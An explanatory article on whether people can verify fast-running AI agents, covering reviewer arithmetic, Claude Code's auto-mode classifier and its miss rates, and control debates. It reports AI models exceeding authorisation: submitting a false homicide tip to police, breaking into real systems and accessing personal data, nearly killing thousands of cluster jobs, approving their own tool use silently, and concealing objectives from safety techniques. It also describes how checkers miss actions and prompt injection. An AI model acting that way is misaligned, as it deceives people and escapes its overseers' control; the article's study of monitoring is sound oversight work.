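# Human authority to verify AI systems that run at full speed

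## What it means to verify an AI system at full speed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as opening web pages, filling in forms, editing files and running commands. A large group of agents can take tens of thousands of actions an hour, far more than people can read. Human authority to verify these systems means that the people responsible for them can still find out whether the agents do only what they have permission to do, without slowing the agents down.

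On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing one such agent, its model Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model filled in the form and claimed to recall a person "matching the description" near the street in question, although the page contained no description. *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. The tip was flagged as spam and the police department did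 not pass it on for investigation, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

The *developer* of a system is the organisation that builds and trains the model. The *operator* is whoever puts it to work, such as a firm that runs an agent for its customers. In Philadelphia, Anthropic was both. *Authorisation* is what the developer and operator have permitted a system to do, explicitly or by reasonable implication. The implied part matters because no rule forbade using the tip form, but nobody who set up that test would have agreed to the system making a false statement to homicide detectives.

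*Verification* means establishing from evidence that a system's behaviour stayed within its authorisation. It concerns conduct, which can exceed that authorisation without any bad motive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, but the intrusions were still unauthorised.

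*Authority to verify* is the right, the access and the practical ability to verify a system and act on the result. An outside auditor may have the right but not the logs, and a company with all the logs may have nobody to read them. *Full speed* means that the system runs without waiting for a person before each action. An operator who wants it to wait can use an *approval prompt*, a request for a person to allow one action before the system takes it. However, people who face many prompts tire and begin to accept them unread. Psychologists call the general tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without examining them *automation bias*.

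A *checker* is a program or device, separate from the system, that compares the system's actions or outputs with a written standard, the *specification*, and accepts or rejects them. Its *miss rate* is the share of unauthorised or dangerous actions that it lets through, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks. What the specification allows can differ from what is authorised. For example, a checker that applied Anthropic's list of prohibitions to the letter would probably have passed the Philadelphia tip.

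### Slowing and checking

People use the word "oversight" for two powers. *Oversight that slows* changes how fast a system acts, or whether it acts at all, through pauses, rate limits, waiting periods and shutdowns. *Oversight that checks* compares what a system does with what it is authorised to do, whether or not anything slows down. The two are easy to confuse in argument, and the 2026 dispute over pacing AI development has involved both.

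In response to the false tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Turning off access slows an AI system without checking what it does. It stops every form submission, honest or false, and doesn't show which earlier submissions went wrong. A rate limit doesn't check submissions either, so an agent limited to one form a day can still send a false tip.

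Anthropic's search after the security incidents is an example of checking AI systems without slowing them. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, the records of what models did and wrote, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The runs had already happened, so the search delayed none of them. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

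*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) makes a related but different distinction, between *control* and *oversight*. It uses *control* only for technical and operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. *Oversight* is either review after the event or a function of management and policy, and its purposes are to detect problems, repair them and create incentives to improve. Under these definitions, a program that checks each action before releasing it counts as control, and so does an emergency stop, which checks nothing. The definitions depend on when and at what level people intervene, and they don't specify whether the intervention produces any knowledge of what the system did.

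Manheim and Homewood's analysis helps most by identifying what control and oversight each require. Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge in real time. Oversight is useless without the ability to detect failures. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for anyone to supervise, but this is not a concern because engineers understand the system well enough to set its limits beforehand. Changes to a large body of software are a harder case. Manheim and Homewood observe that even the programmers who maintain such software often do not understand the effects of a change, so a person watching the changes adds little, while automated tests or a formal guarantee can add a lot. Slowing an agent to a reviewer's pace gives the reviewer time, but not an idea of what a bad action looks like. A person whose job is to approve a computation already made supplies only what Manheim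 and Homewood call "a veneer of human oversight".

In practice, the two powers depend on each other. A check that finds a problem is of little use if nobody can stop the system. Anthropic also made the return of internet access conditional on a working check.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose that a group of agents takes N actions an hour and that a person needs t seconds to review one. Each hour of agent work then creates N·t seconds of reviewing, and one reviewer supplies 3,600 seconds, so keeping up takes

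N·t / 3600 reviewers.

If 1,200 agents each take 60 actions an hour, together they take 72,000. At 30 seconds a review, the formula gives 72,000 × 30 / 3600 = 600 reviewers on duty at any given moment, or one for every two agents. Filling those posts around the clock with people on 40-hour weeks takes about 2,500 people. One action a minute is also slow for software. At one action a second, the same group of agents needs 36,000 reviewers on duty.

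Faster reviewing is of limited help. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (Orban, 2026), a speculative model of institutions by an independent researcher, puts a bare human assessment at between 0.2 and 2 seconds. At 2 seconds, the group of 1,200 needs only 40 reviewers, but each must make 1,800 judgments an hour, a pace that hardly allows for review.

An understaffed team falls behind at a steady rate. If agents take 72,000 actions an hour and a hundred reviewers spend 30 seconds on each, the team can review only 12,000 an hour and the backlog grows by 60,000. After an eight-hour day, the backlog is 480,000 actions, which would take the whole team another 40 hours to review. Orban proposes a rate limit to bound the backlog. In this example, the team could review every action if the limit were 12,000 an hour, but that would cut the agents' speed by five-sixths.

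The usual way out is to review a random sample. If a reviewer sees each action with probability f, independently of the others, then any one bad action escapes with probability 1−f, and all of k bad actions escape with probability (1−f)^k. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1−f)^k.

For the group of 1,200 agents, at 30 seconds a review, this gives:

| Share reviewed | Reviewers on duty | 1 bad action | 10 bad actions | 100 bad actions |
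|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 30 | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 60 | 10% | 65% | over 99% |
| 50% | 300 | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |

Sampling works well for catching actions that an agent repeats often. If an agent does something forbidden a hundred times an hour, six people reviewing 1% of its actions are more likely than not to notice. Sampling is nearly useless for catching a single disastrous action, because a team must review 95% of all actions to have a 95% chance of seeing it, which takes 570 of the original 600 reviewers. Sampling also misses most instances of a repeated action. If there are a hundred bad actions, a 1% sample will find one on average.

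The formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers recognise every bad action they see. If they miss a fraction m of them, f becomes f(1−m). At a 1% sample and a 20% miss rate, the chance of catching at least one of a hundred bad actions drops from 63% to 55%. A worse failure occurs when bad actions never enter the pool being sampled, because no choice of f can catch them. Anthropic's first search, in July 2026, covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models had also had internet access. That set included an intrusion from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

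Companies use machines to read transcripts because there are too many for people to read. Even at 30 seconds each, which is surely too little for a whole transcript, the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's later search would occupy about 2,000 people for a year, and the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed would occupy 38. Machine review removes the shortage of readers but adds uncertainty about the miss rate of the reviewing model, which in this case came from the same family as the models under review.

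### When the finding comes too late

Checking an act after it happens works well when someone can reverse it. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a bank that misses a fraudulent payment as it happens can sometimes catch it soon enough to cancel the transaction. How soon a check detects a problem matters as much as whether it does, and some acts cannot be reversed however soon they are detected.

The harm in one of Anthropic's four incidents was only partly reversible. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, collected further credentials, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. An administrator can restore the settings and issue new credentials, provided nobody has used the old ones in the meantime, but nobody can undo the access to the personal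 information. A perfect search of the logs months later would establish what happened, let the company notify the people affected and might prevent a repeat. Manheim and Homewood count preventing repeats among the benefits of late review, along with warning other firms and giving managers an incentive to reduce risks beforehand, but these benefits come too late to protect the person whose data the model accessed.

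So a responsible operator needs to sort actions by whether they can be undone. Reversible actions can run at full speed and be reviewed later, as long as the review happens while they can still be undone. Irreversible actions must be checked first, and at full speed a machine has to do the checking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses dangers from the company's own models, makes a similar division, with separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of those models.

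### Where a check can sit

A check can take place in the model, in the software around it, in the hardware, or outside the company. These places differ most in how much the system being checked can affect the result.

A developer can train a model to refuse certain acts or to review its own plan before acting. This adds almost no delay, and the check is present wherever the model is used. But the same network both acts and judges the act, so a fault in its conduct is likely to be in its judgment too. The model that wrote the Philadelphia tip would have had to recognise what was wrong with it. In its filing for a public share sale, Anthropic acknowledges that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

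The surrounding software includes permission systems, closed test environments (sandboxes), programs that classify each action as safe or unsafe, and monitors that read the logs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* sorts the company's measures by timing. Asynchronous monitoring reads records afterwards, while blocking interventions, such as sandboxes, classifiers and code review, can prevent an action. Software of this kind can monitor every action and keep up with the AI system. Its weakness is that a model able to edit the software around it could, in principle, edit the checks on its own actions. Anthropic told investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code", and that misaligned behaviour in internal use could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems.

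Hardware controls are harder to tamper with. Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI* (2025) describes chips that connect only to approved other chips, run a model no faster than a set speed, or stop when a licence for a fixed amount of computation runs out. Cryptography binds the software to the chip, so many attacks would have to defeat the hardware as well. These controls mostly slow a system down. A chip that enforces a speed limit cannot distinguish a false police tip from a true one, so the meaning of what the system produces has to be checked elsewhere.

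Reviewers outside the company are furthest from the system and usually have the least access to evidence. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report*. According to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, and they expect different terms in future. Still, a review of a company's account of its models tests the company's reasoning, but it can confirm very little about what the models did. Better access would not remove every difficulty, because AI systems are changing faster than auditors' methods for evaluating them, as Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors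 keep up with frontier AI development?*

### The argument that people cannot keep this authority

In May 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in the journal *Science*. He argued that people may be free in theory to criticise what a machine does, but that machines can act so fast that the criticism arrives long after it has stopped mattering. If we start a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that we lack the information to intervene before it finishes, he warned, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. Wiener proposed that human understanding of machines should advance in step with their performance. One of his examples was a program that had learned to beat its own author at checkers.

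Arthur Samuel of IBM replied in *Science* that September that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from those intentions by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel was answering a claim about will, but Wiener's argument about speed does not depend on machines having one. A program without a will can finish carrying out a mistaken instruction before anybody reads the log. Samuel's other premise is also weaker now. In 1960 a programmer could in principle find the line of code responsible for a result. Satya Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, points out that this kind of tracing worked for conventional software but fails for current models, because nobody can attribute a given output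 to particular training data or settings inside the network. Samuel's view that people are responsible for the machines they build and set going still holds.

The strongest current version of the pessimistic case is *Control Inversion* (2025), an essay by Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Its thesis, given in the subtitle, is that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". For Aguirre, meaningful control requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. Aguirre expects such control to fail, partly because controlling a system with goals of its own is a contest in which the system is faster and more capable than people. Competition between companies and between states also pushes everyone to delegate more and supervise less.

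The remaining reason bears most directly on verification because it does not depend on the system being hostile. Aguirre argues that even if a superintelligent system wanted to remain under control, the gap in speed and complexity would leave its overseers unable to follow what they were approving. The reviewer calculation shows a modest version of this problem. Managers who cannot read 72,000 actions an hour will ask for a summary, and an AI will write it. They will still have the right to verify the system but not the ability, because they will have no independent way to test the summary on which they base their decisions.

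A check does not have to be as clever as the system it checks. Nadella, who runs Microsoft, proposes to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it" by treating a model as a company treats a powerful employee who might err or be compromised. He would give the model an identity and few privileges, log what it does, and surround it with conventional software whose limits engineers can test. An agent with no access to a payment system cannot make payments, however well it reasons. Mathematics provides an even clearer example. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, contrasts AI systems that broke into other companies' computers during testing with an OpenAI system whose new mathematical results came with proofs that others could check independently. Taylor, who runs an AI company, thinks the general capacity to check is falling behind and wants public, standardised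 testing tools to close the gap.

Containment and proof cannot answer some questions, such as whether a model has an objective it would not admit to. To address these questions, Jacob Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, plans to train a separate AI on many experiments on the model under study. This AI would turn each question into a testable criterion and produce evidence that people can justifiably trust. This is a research plan from July 2026, and the separate AI would itself need verifying.

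How well the answer works depends on whether people can specify the authorisation in writing. Manheim and Homewood say that where the context changes or the scope of action is unconstrained, it is impossible to design controls that limit failures, at least until someone can build reliable models of the world with provable claims. Payment limits and mathematical theorems are specific enough, but the instruction "Perform example tasks on random web pages" was not, and it led to a false police tip from a small model that was far from superintelligent. Aguirre's case is therefore strongest where agents have open-ended tasks and broad access, which is also where they are most useful to the people who buy them. It looks too pessimistic for narrow work, because a simple program can refuse payments above a fixed sum however intelligent the agent is, provided that the agent cannot rewrite the program.

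### Anthropic's statement to investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", as quoted by Kornbluh (2026) in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*. Press accounts of the filing give some of the reasons. Mills reports the warning that the pace of autonomous work alone could exceed human reviewers' ability to monitor actions. Nolan reports that Anthropic says its ability to measure how well its models are aligned, meaning how closely their aims match their developers' intentions, may "decline as a result" of the models' growing skill at getting around safety techniques.

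In the risk factors section of a filing, companies list whatever might hurt shareholders, partly so that shareholders cannot later complain that they were not warned. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. The word "may" describes a possibility, so Anthropic is not admitting that it has already released a model it could not verify. It does concede that being unable to verify a model would not necessarily prevent deployment.

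Two months earlier, in the August *Risk Report*, Anthropic had judged it "very unlikely" that the models it covered had severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company. That judgment about particular models is compatible with the later warning about what the company may do. But Anthropic lists among the judgment's limitations the possibility that its models recognise when they are being tested more often than it believes. If they do, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they behave at work, and verification has to rely more on checking what the agents actually do.

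## Approving a coding agent's actions one by one

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. It edits files on a developer's computer, runs commands and can reach servers and databases the developer can access. By default, it used to stop and ask the developer for approval before each command or file change. Approval prompts slow the agent, and they serve as a check on its actions only if the developer reads them.

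During 2026 Anthropic moved most of these decisions to a program. In March it released *auto mode*, in which a second language model, the *classifier*, reviews the agent's proposed actions and blocks those it rates as dangerous. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, offered it as a trial to Team plan customers and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's reasons. On 22 October Anthropic said most of its Claude apps would follow within a week. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan from release 2.1.283. People can still switch back to prompts.

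### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic reported in August that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Careful users could also approve most prompts, because if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are better evidence of whether they are careless. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules, such as those allowing any Python program, were broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed.

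*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and traces 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run.

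Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code aren't much more careful than others when approving its actions. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agents wrote. Of these, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who had not (70% against 43%). The figures are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues did not design the sample to be representative. But awareness of the risk did not go with closer review, which raises a doubt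 about Article 14 of the EU AI Act, since it relies on the overseers of high-risk systems staying aware of automation bias.

### The planted commands

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester allowed it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered.

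People blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People also blocked a smaller share as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Adding human review after the classifier would have helped very little. The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers blocked only 6 of those. Combining the two would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, but a person would have had to review every action that the classifier allowed.

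The 13.6% may understate how often developers would block harmful commands in their own work, because the testers had no project of their own at risk. Anthropic also sells the product that scored higher. The article reports no false alarm rate from this study for the testers or the classifier, even though a checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment in which 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these. But they made only 18 decisions, each in plain language, and more than a third of the actions should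 have been refused, whereas a coding agent produces a long stream of terse commands, nearly all of them harmless.

Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion as the tester study but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, auto mode will look safer than it is.

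### How the classifier reaches a decision

The classifier examines only some of the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its engineers' account from March, describe the order of events:

1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or the user's organisation has written. A *deny* rule blocks an action, an *allow* rule lets it through and an *ask* rule brings up an approval prompt. Auto mode suspends allow rules that would permit arbitrary code.
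2. Actions on a built-in allowlist, such as reading and searching files, go ahead. So do edits to files in the project folder, because developers can review and reverse them with version control, the software that keeps earlier versions of their code. Some protected files, including the agent's own settings, are exceptions.
3. Everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to a fast filter. This is the classifier under instructions to give a single yes or no, without reasoning, and to err towards blocking.
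4. If the fast filter flags the action, the same model considers it again and reasons step by step before it decides. This slower stage removes most of the false alarms.

The specification is a long text that Anthropic writes and customers can extend. In March it contained more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation or disabling logs. Under the specification, the classifier must also treat anything the agent decides to do as unauthorised unless the user has asked for it, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

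The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. An agent trying to finish a task can argue convincingly that an action is safe, for instance by claiming that the user implicitly approved it, and a classifier that read the argument might accept it. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the outputs of its tools, the classifier did worse on the company's test set of overeager actions. Leaving out tool outputs also protects against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. However, the classifier then lacks some relevant context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

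After a block, the agent receives a notice and looks for another way to do the task. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring back the approval prompts. If nobody was present, the March version ended the process at that point. According to the later documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working.

This check can stop irreversible actions because it happens before they run. In one long session at Anthropic, the agent tried to kill processes on about two thousand *pods*, the units a computing cluster uses to run programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

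Each action that the classifier examines is delayed by an exchange with Anthropic's servers. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives a median of 3.2 seconds per approval for a different model-based approver. A delay of that length slows an agent that could otherwise run a command every second, but it is short compared with waiting for a developer to return from lunch.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

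Anthropic published the classifier's first error rates in March. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, the classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.4%. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 11% miss rate in the August tester study comes from a different test set, with planted commands that were clearly dangerous, so the lower rate is not evidence that the classifier improved.

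Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, a number chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. At the March error rates, the classifier would, on average, let through 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 dangerous actions and block 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 acceptable ones. The table applies the other published rates to the same 10,000 actions.

| Check | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed | Acceptable actions blocked |
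|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone (March) | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
| Both stages (March) | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| Classifier on planted commands (August) | 8.9 | 1.1 | not reported |
| Paid testers on planted commands (August) | 1.4 | 8.6 | not reported |

The reasoning stage saves developers about 800 false alarms but lets through one additional dangerous action. Even with this stage, only about one block in six is correct, so a person reviewing the blocks would mostly see mistakes and might learn to approve blocked actions without checking them.

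If misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten dangerous actions gets past both stages is 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84%. The group of 1,200 agents in the earlier calculation took 72,000 actions an hour. At that speed, if one action in a thousand were dangerous, the classifier would let through about 12 every hour, even though it is much better than a tired person.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he also points to the 11% that it let through, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

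### When the permission is unclear

In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to shared code), and the classifier treated this as permission for a *force push*, which can overwrite the project's shared history.

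Outside researchers have concentrated on this weakness. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in the spring on 128 tasks whose wording deliberately left the scope or the risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's permission, partly because 36.8% of all actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never examines. For example, an agent that lacks the expected command for deleting a record can sometimes delete it by editing the file that holds it.

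*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) compared the permission checkers in three products on the same kind of task. Claude Code's checker let through 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, the one in OpenAI's Codex let through 78 of 84, and the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code let through 28 of 35. Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the rates are not directly comparable. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

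Yang and colleagues found that the checkers erred largely because nobody had told them the limits they were supposed to enforce. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The answer key allowed only the user's own, but the agent proposed deleting someone else's and the checker approved. Stronger models did not fix the problem. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%.

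The 67% differs from the original 13 in 24 because the checker's decisions varied between passes. In three passes over the same 24 actions, with the original requests, it let through 13, 10 and 16. An operator therefore cannot assume that the checker will block an action it has blocked before.

The scope sentences came from the benchmark's answer key and were complete. Real users will leave things out, and Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken statements. Even so, the size of the effect suggests that many of these misses occur because no one has stated what is authorised, and that a more capable checker would not fix them.

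A clear request does not help if the command does more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* describes a task in which the user told the agent to run a deployment tool, and auto mode allowed it. The tool also overwrote the project's source code with a comment. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of what changed. This caught the damage, and the median approval took no longer than without the report. Willison describes a malicious version, in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to fetch files with a helper program that in fact steals data.

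### Writing the policy instead of approving the act

A developer in auto mode no longer decides most individual actions but keeps considerable formal authority. The developer can write deny and ask rules, list the servers and code repositories that the classifier should trust, state limits in conversation, read the session record and go back to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

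Yan's experiment tested whether people use this kind of authority well. One group set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four kinds of action before the simulated day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules (81%), which sent those decisions back to approval prompts. They then blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved actions one by one, yet felt no less in control than the other groups. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The experiment was small, and some of the rule writers joined after random assignment had ended, but it is a reason not to assume that a written policy settles the decisions it covers.

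A limit that a developer states only in conversation may be lost. If the developer types "don't push", the classifier will block attempts to send code to the shared repository. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to fit the model's capacity. If the shortening removes the message, the classifier may stop enforcing the limit. A deny rule avoids this because fixed software enforces it outside the conversation.

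Users may also have less authority than the controls suggest. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems and tries out five commercial agents. It concludes that the commercial products often force people to choose between constant prompts and AI reviewers that reveal little about their decisions. When Michael and Roesner set a tool to "Needs approval" in the ordinary Claude chatbot, Claude sometimes approved its own use of the tool without telling them. None of the 21 proposals came with a proof that its software enforces the rules correctly.

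The classifier also needs verifying, and Anthropic does most of this work. It hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate across the attacks, including cases Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, fell from 12% to 7%. Another contractor, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so this result reflects the agents' own resistance much more than the classifier's. The tests by Ji and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues are more independent, but each describes the product at one moment, and Anthropic can change the model behind the classifier from its own servers.

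Random sampling is again a poor way to find rare misses, since fewer than two of the roughly 9,950 actions the classifier allowed in the example above are dangerous. Claude Code's list of recently blocked actions helps people find false alarms but not misses, which look like any other permitted action. It would be more effective to plant dangerous commands in a harmless test environment and count how many get through, as Anthropic did with its testers.

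The classifier runs separately from the agent, and its default rules forbid the agent to alter session records or operate its own permission controls. But the classifier and the agent are usually both Claude models, so they may share blind spots. The agent may also be able to alter one of the classifier's inputs, a file of standing instructions called CLAUDE.md. The documentation's list of protected files doesn't include CLAUDE.md, so an agent might be able to edit it without review, although the classifier could see the edit later.

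### What happens to the reviewer's skill

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes a similar arrangement in factories and process plants. It argues that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. The operator needs understanding to diagnose the fault and manual skill to take over, but physical skills "deteriorate when they are not used". An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target.

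Claude Code's fallback recreates this difficulty. After three blocks in a row, a developer who may not have looked at the session for an hour is prompted to approve an action that has just been blocked automatically. This is probably one of the developer's hardest decisions of the day, and they have to make it with little recent practice and without having followed the events that led to it.

The survey of developers by Wu and colleagues found signs of strain but did not directly measure lost skill. Of those surveyed, 69% agreed that reviewing line by line cannot keep up with the code agents produce, and 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Those who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that people with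 more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. None of this evidence comes from tracking the same people over time, so it cannot show whether they lost ability or chose to spend less effort. The fall from 17% to 5% in the tester study happened within single sessions and looks like fatigue, which rest can cure. Regaining lost skill would take practice, and some developers seem to know this, since 51% said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.

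A good reply to pessimism about human reviewers is that they have been reviewing individual actions when they should be reviewing plans. The same users who reject 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, when the developer is thinking about the task. Developers can also review one plan an hour however fast the agent works, because the number of plans need not grow with the number of actions.

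The 39% is evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones. A developer may reject a plan because it is clumsy or solves the wrong problem, and nobody tested whether reviewers would notice dangerous steps planted in these plans. An agent can also issue an unauthorised command partway through a sensible plan. Plan review therefore still needs a checker on the individual actions. The plan could tell that checker which files, jobs and servers the agent may touch, which is the information it most often lacked in the tests by Yang and colleagues. When agents received such statements at the start of 384 repeated tasks, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

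## Automated share trading: trading pauses and pre-trade checks

Computers have traded shares faster than people can follow for well over a decade, and US trading rules now include both pauses that slow trading and checks on individual orders. Exchanges pause trading when prices move too far too quickly. Brokers, the firms that send orders to the exchanges, must run software that tests each order before it leaves. The pauses took much of their present form in response to a crash in May 2010, and the order tests became law later that year. In August 2012, Knight Capital, which lacked adequate tests, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

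### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated, and reconstructed the fall almost second by second in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The SEC is the federal regulator of share trading, and the CFTC is the federal regulator of futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date.

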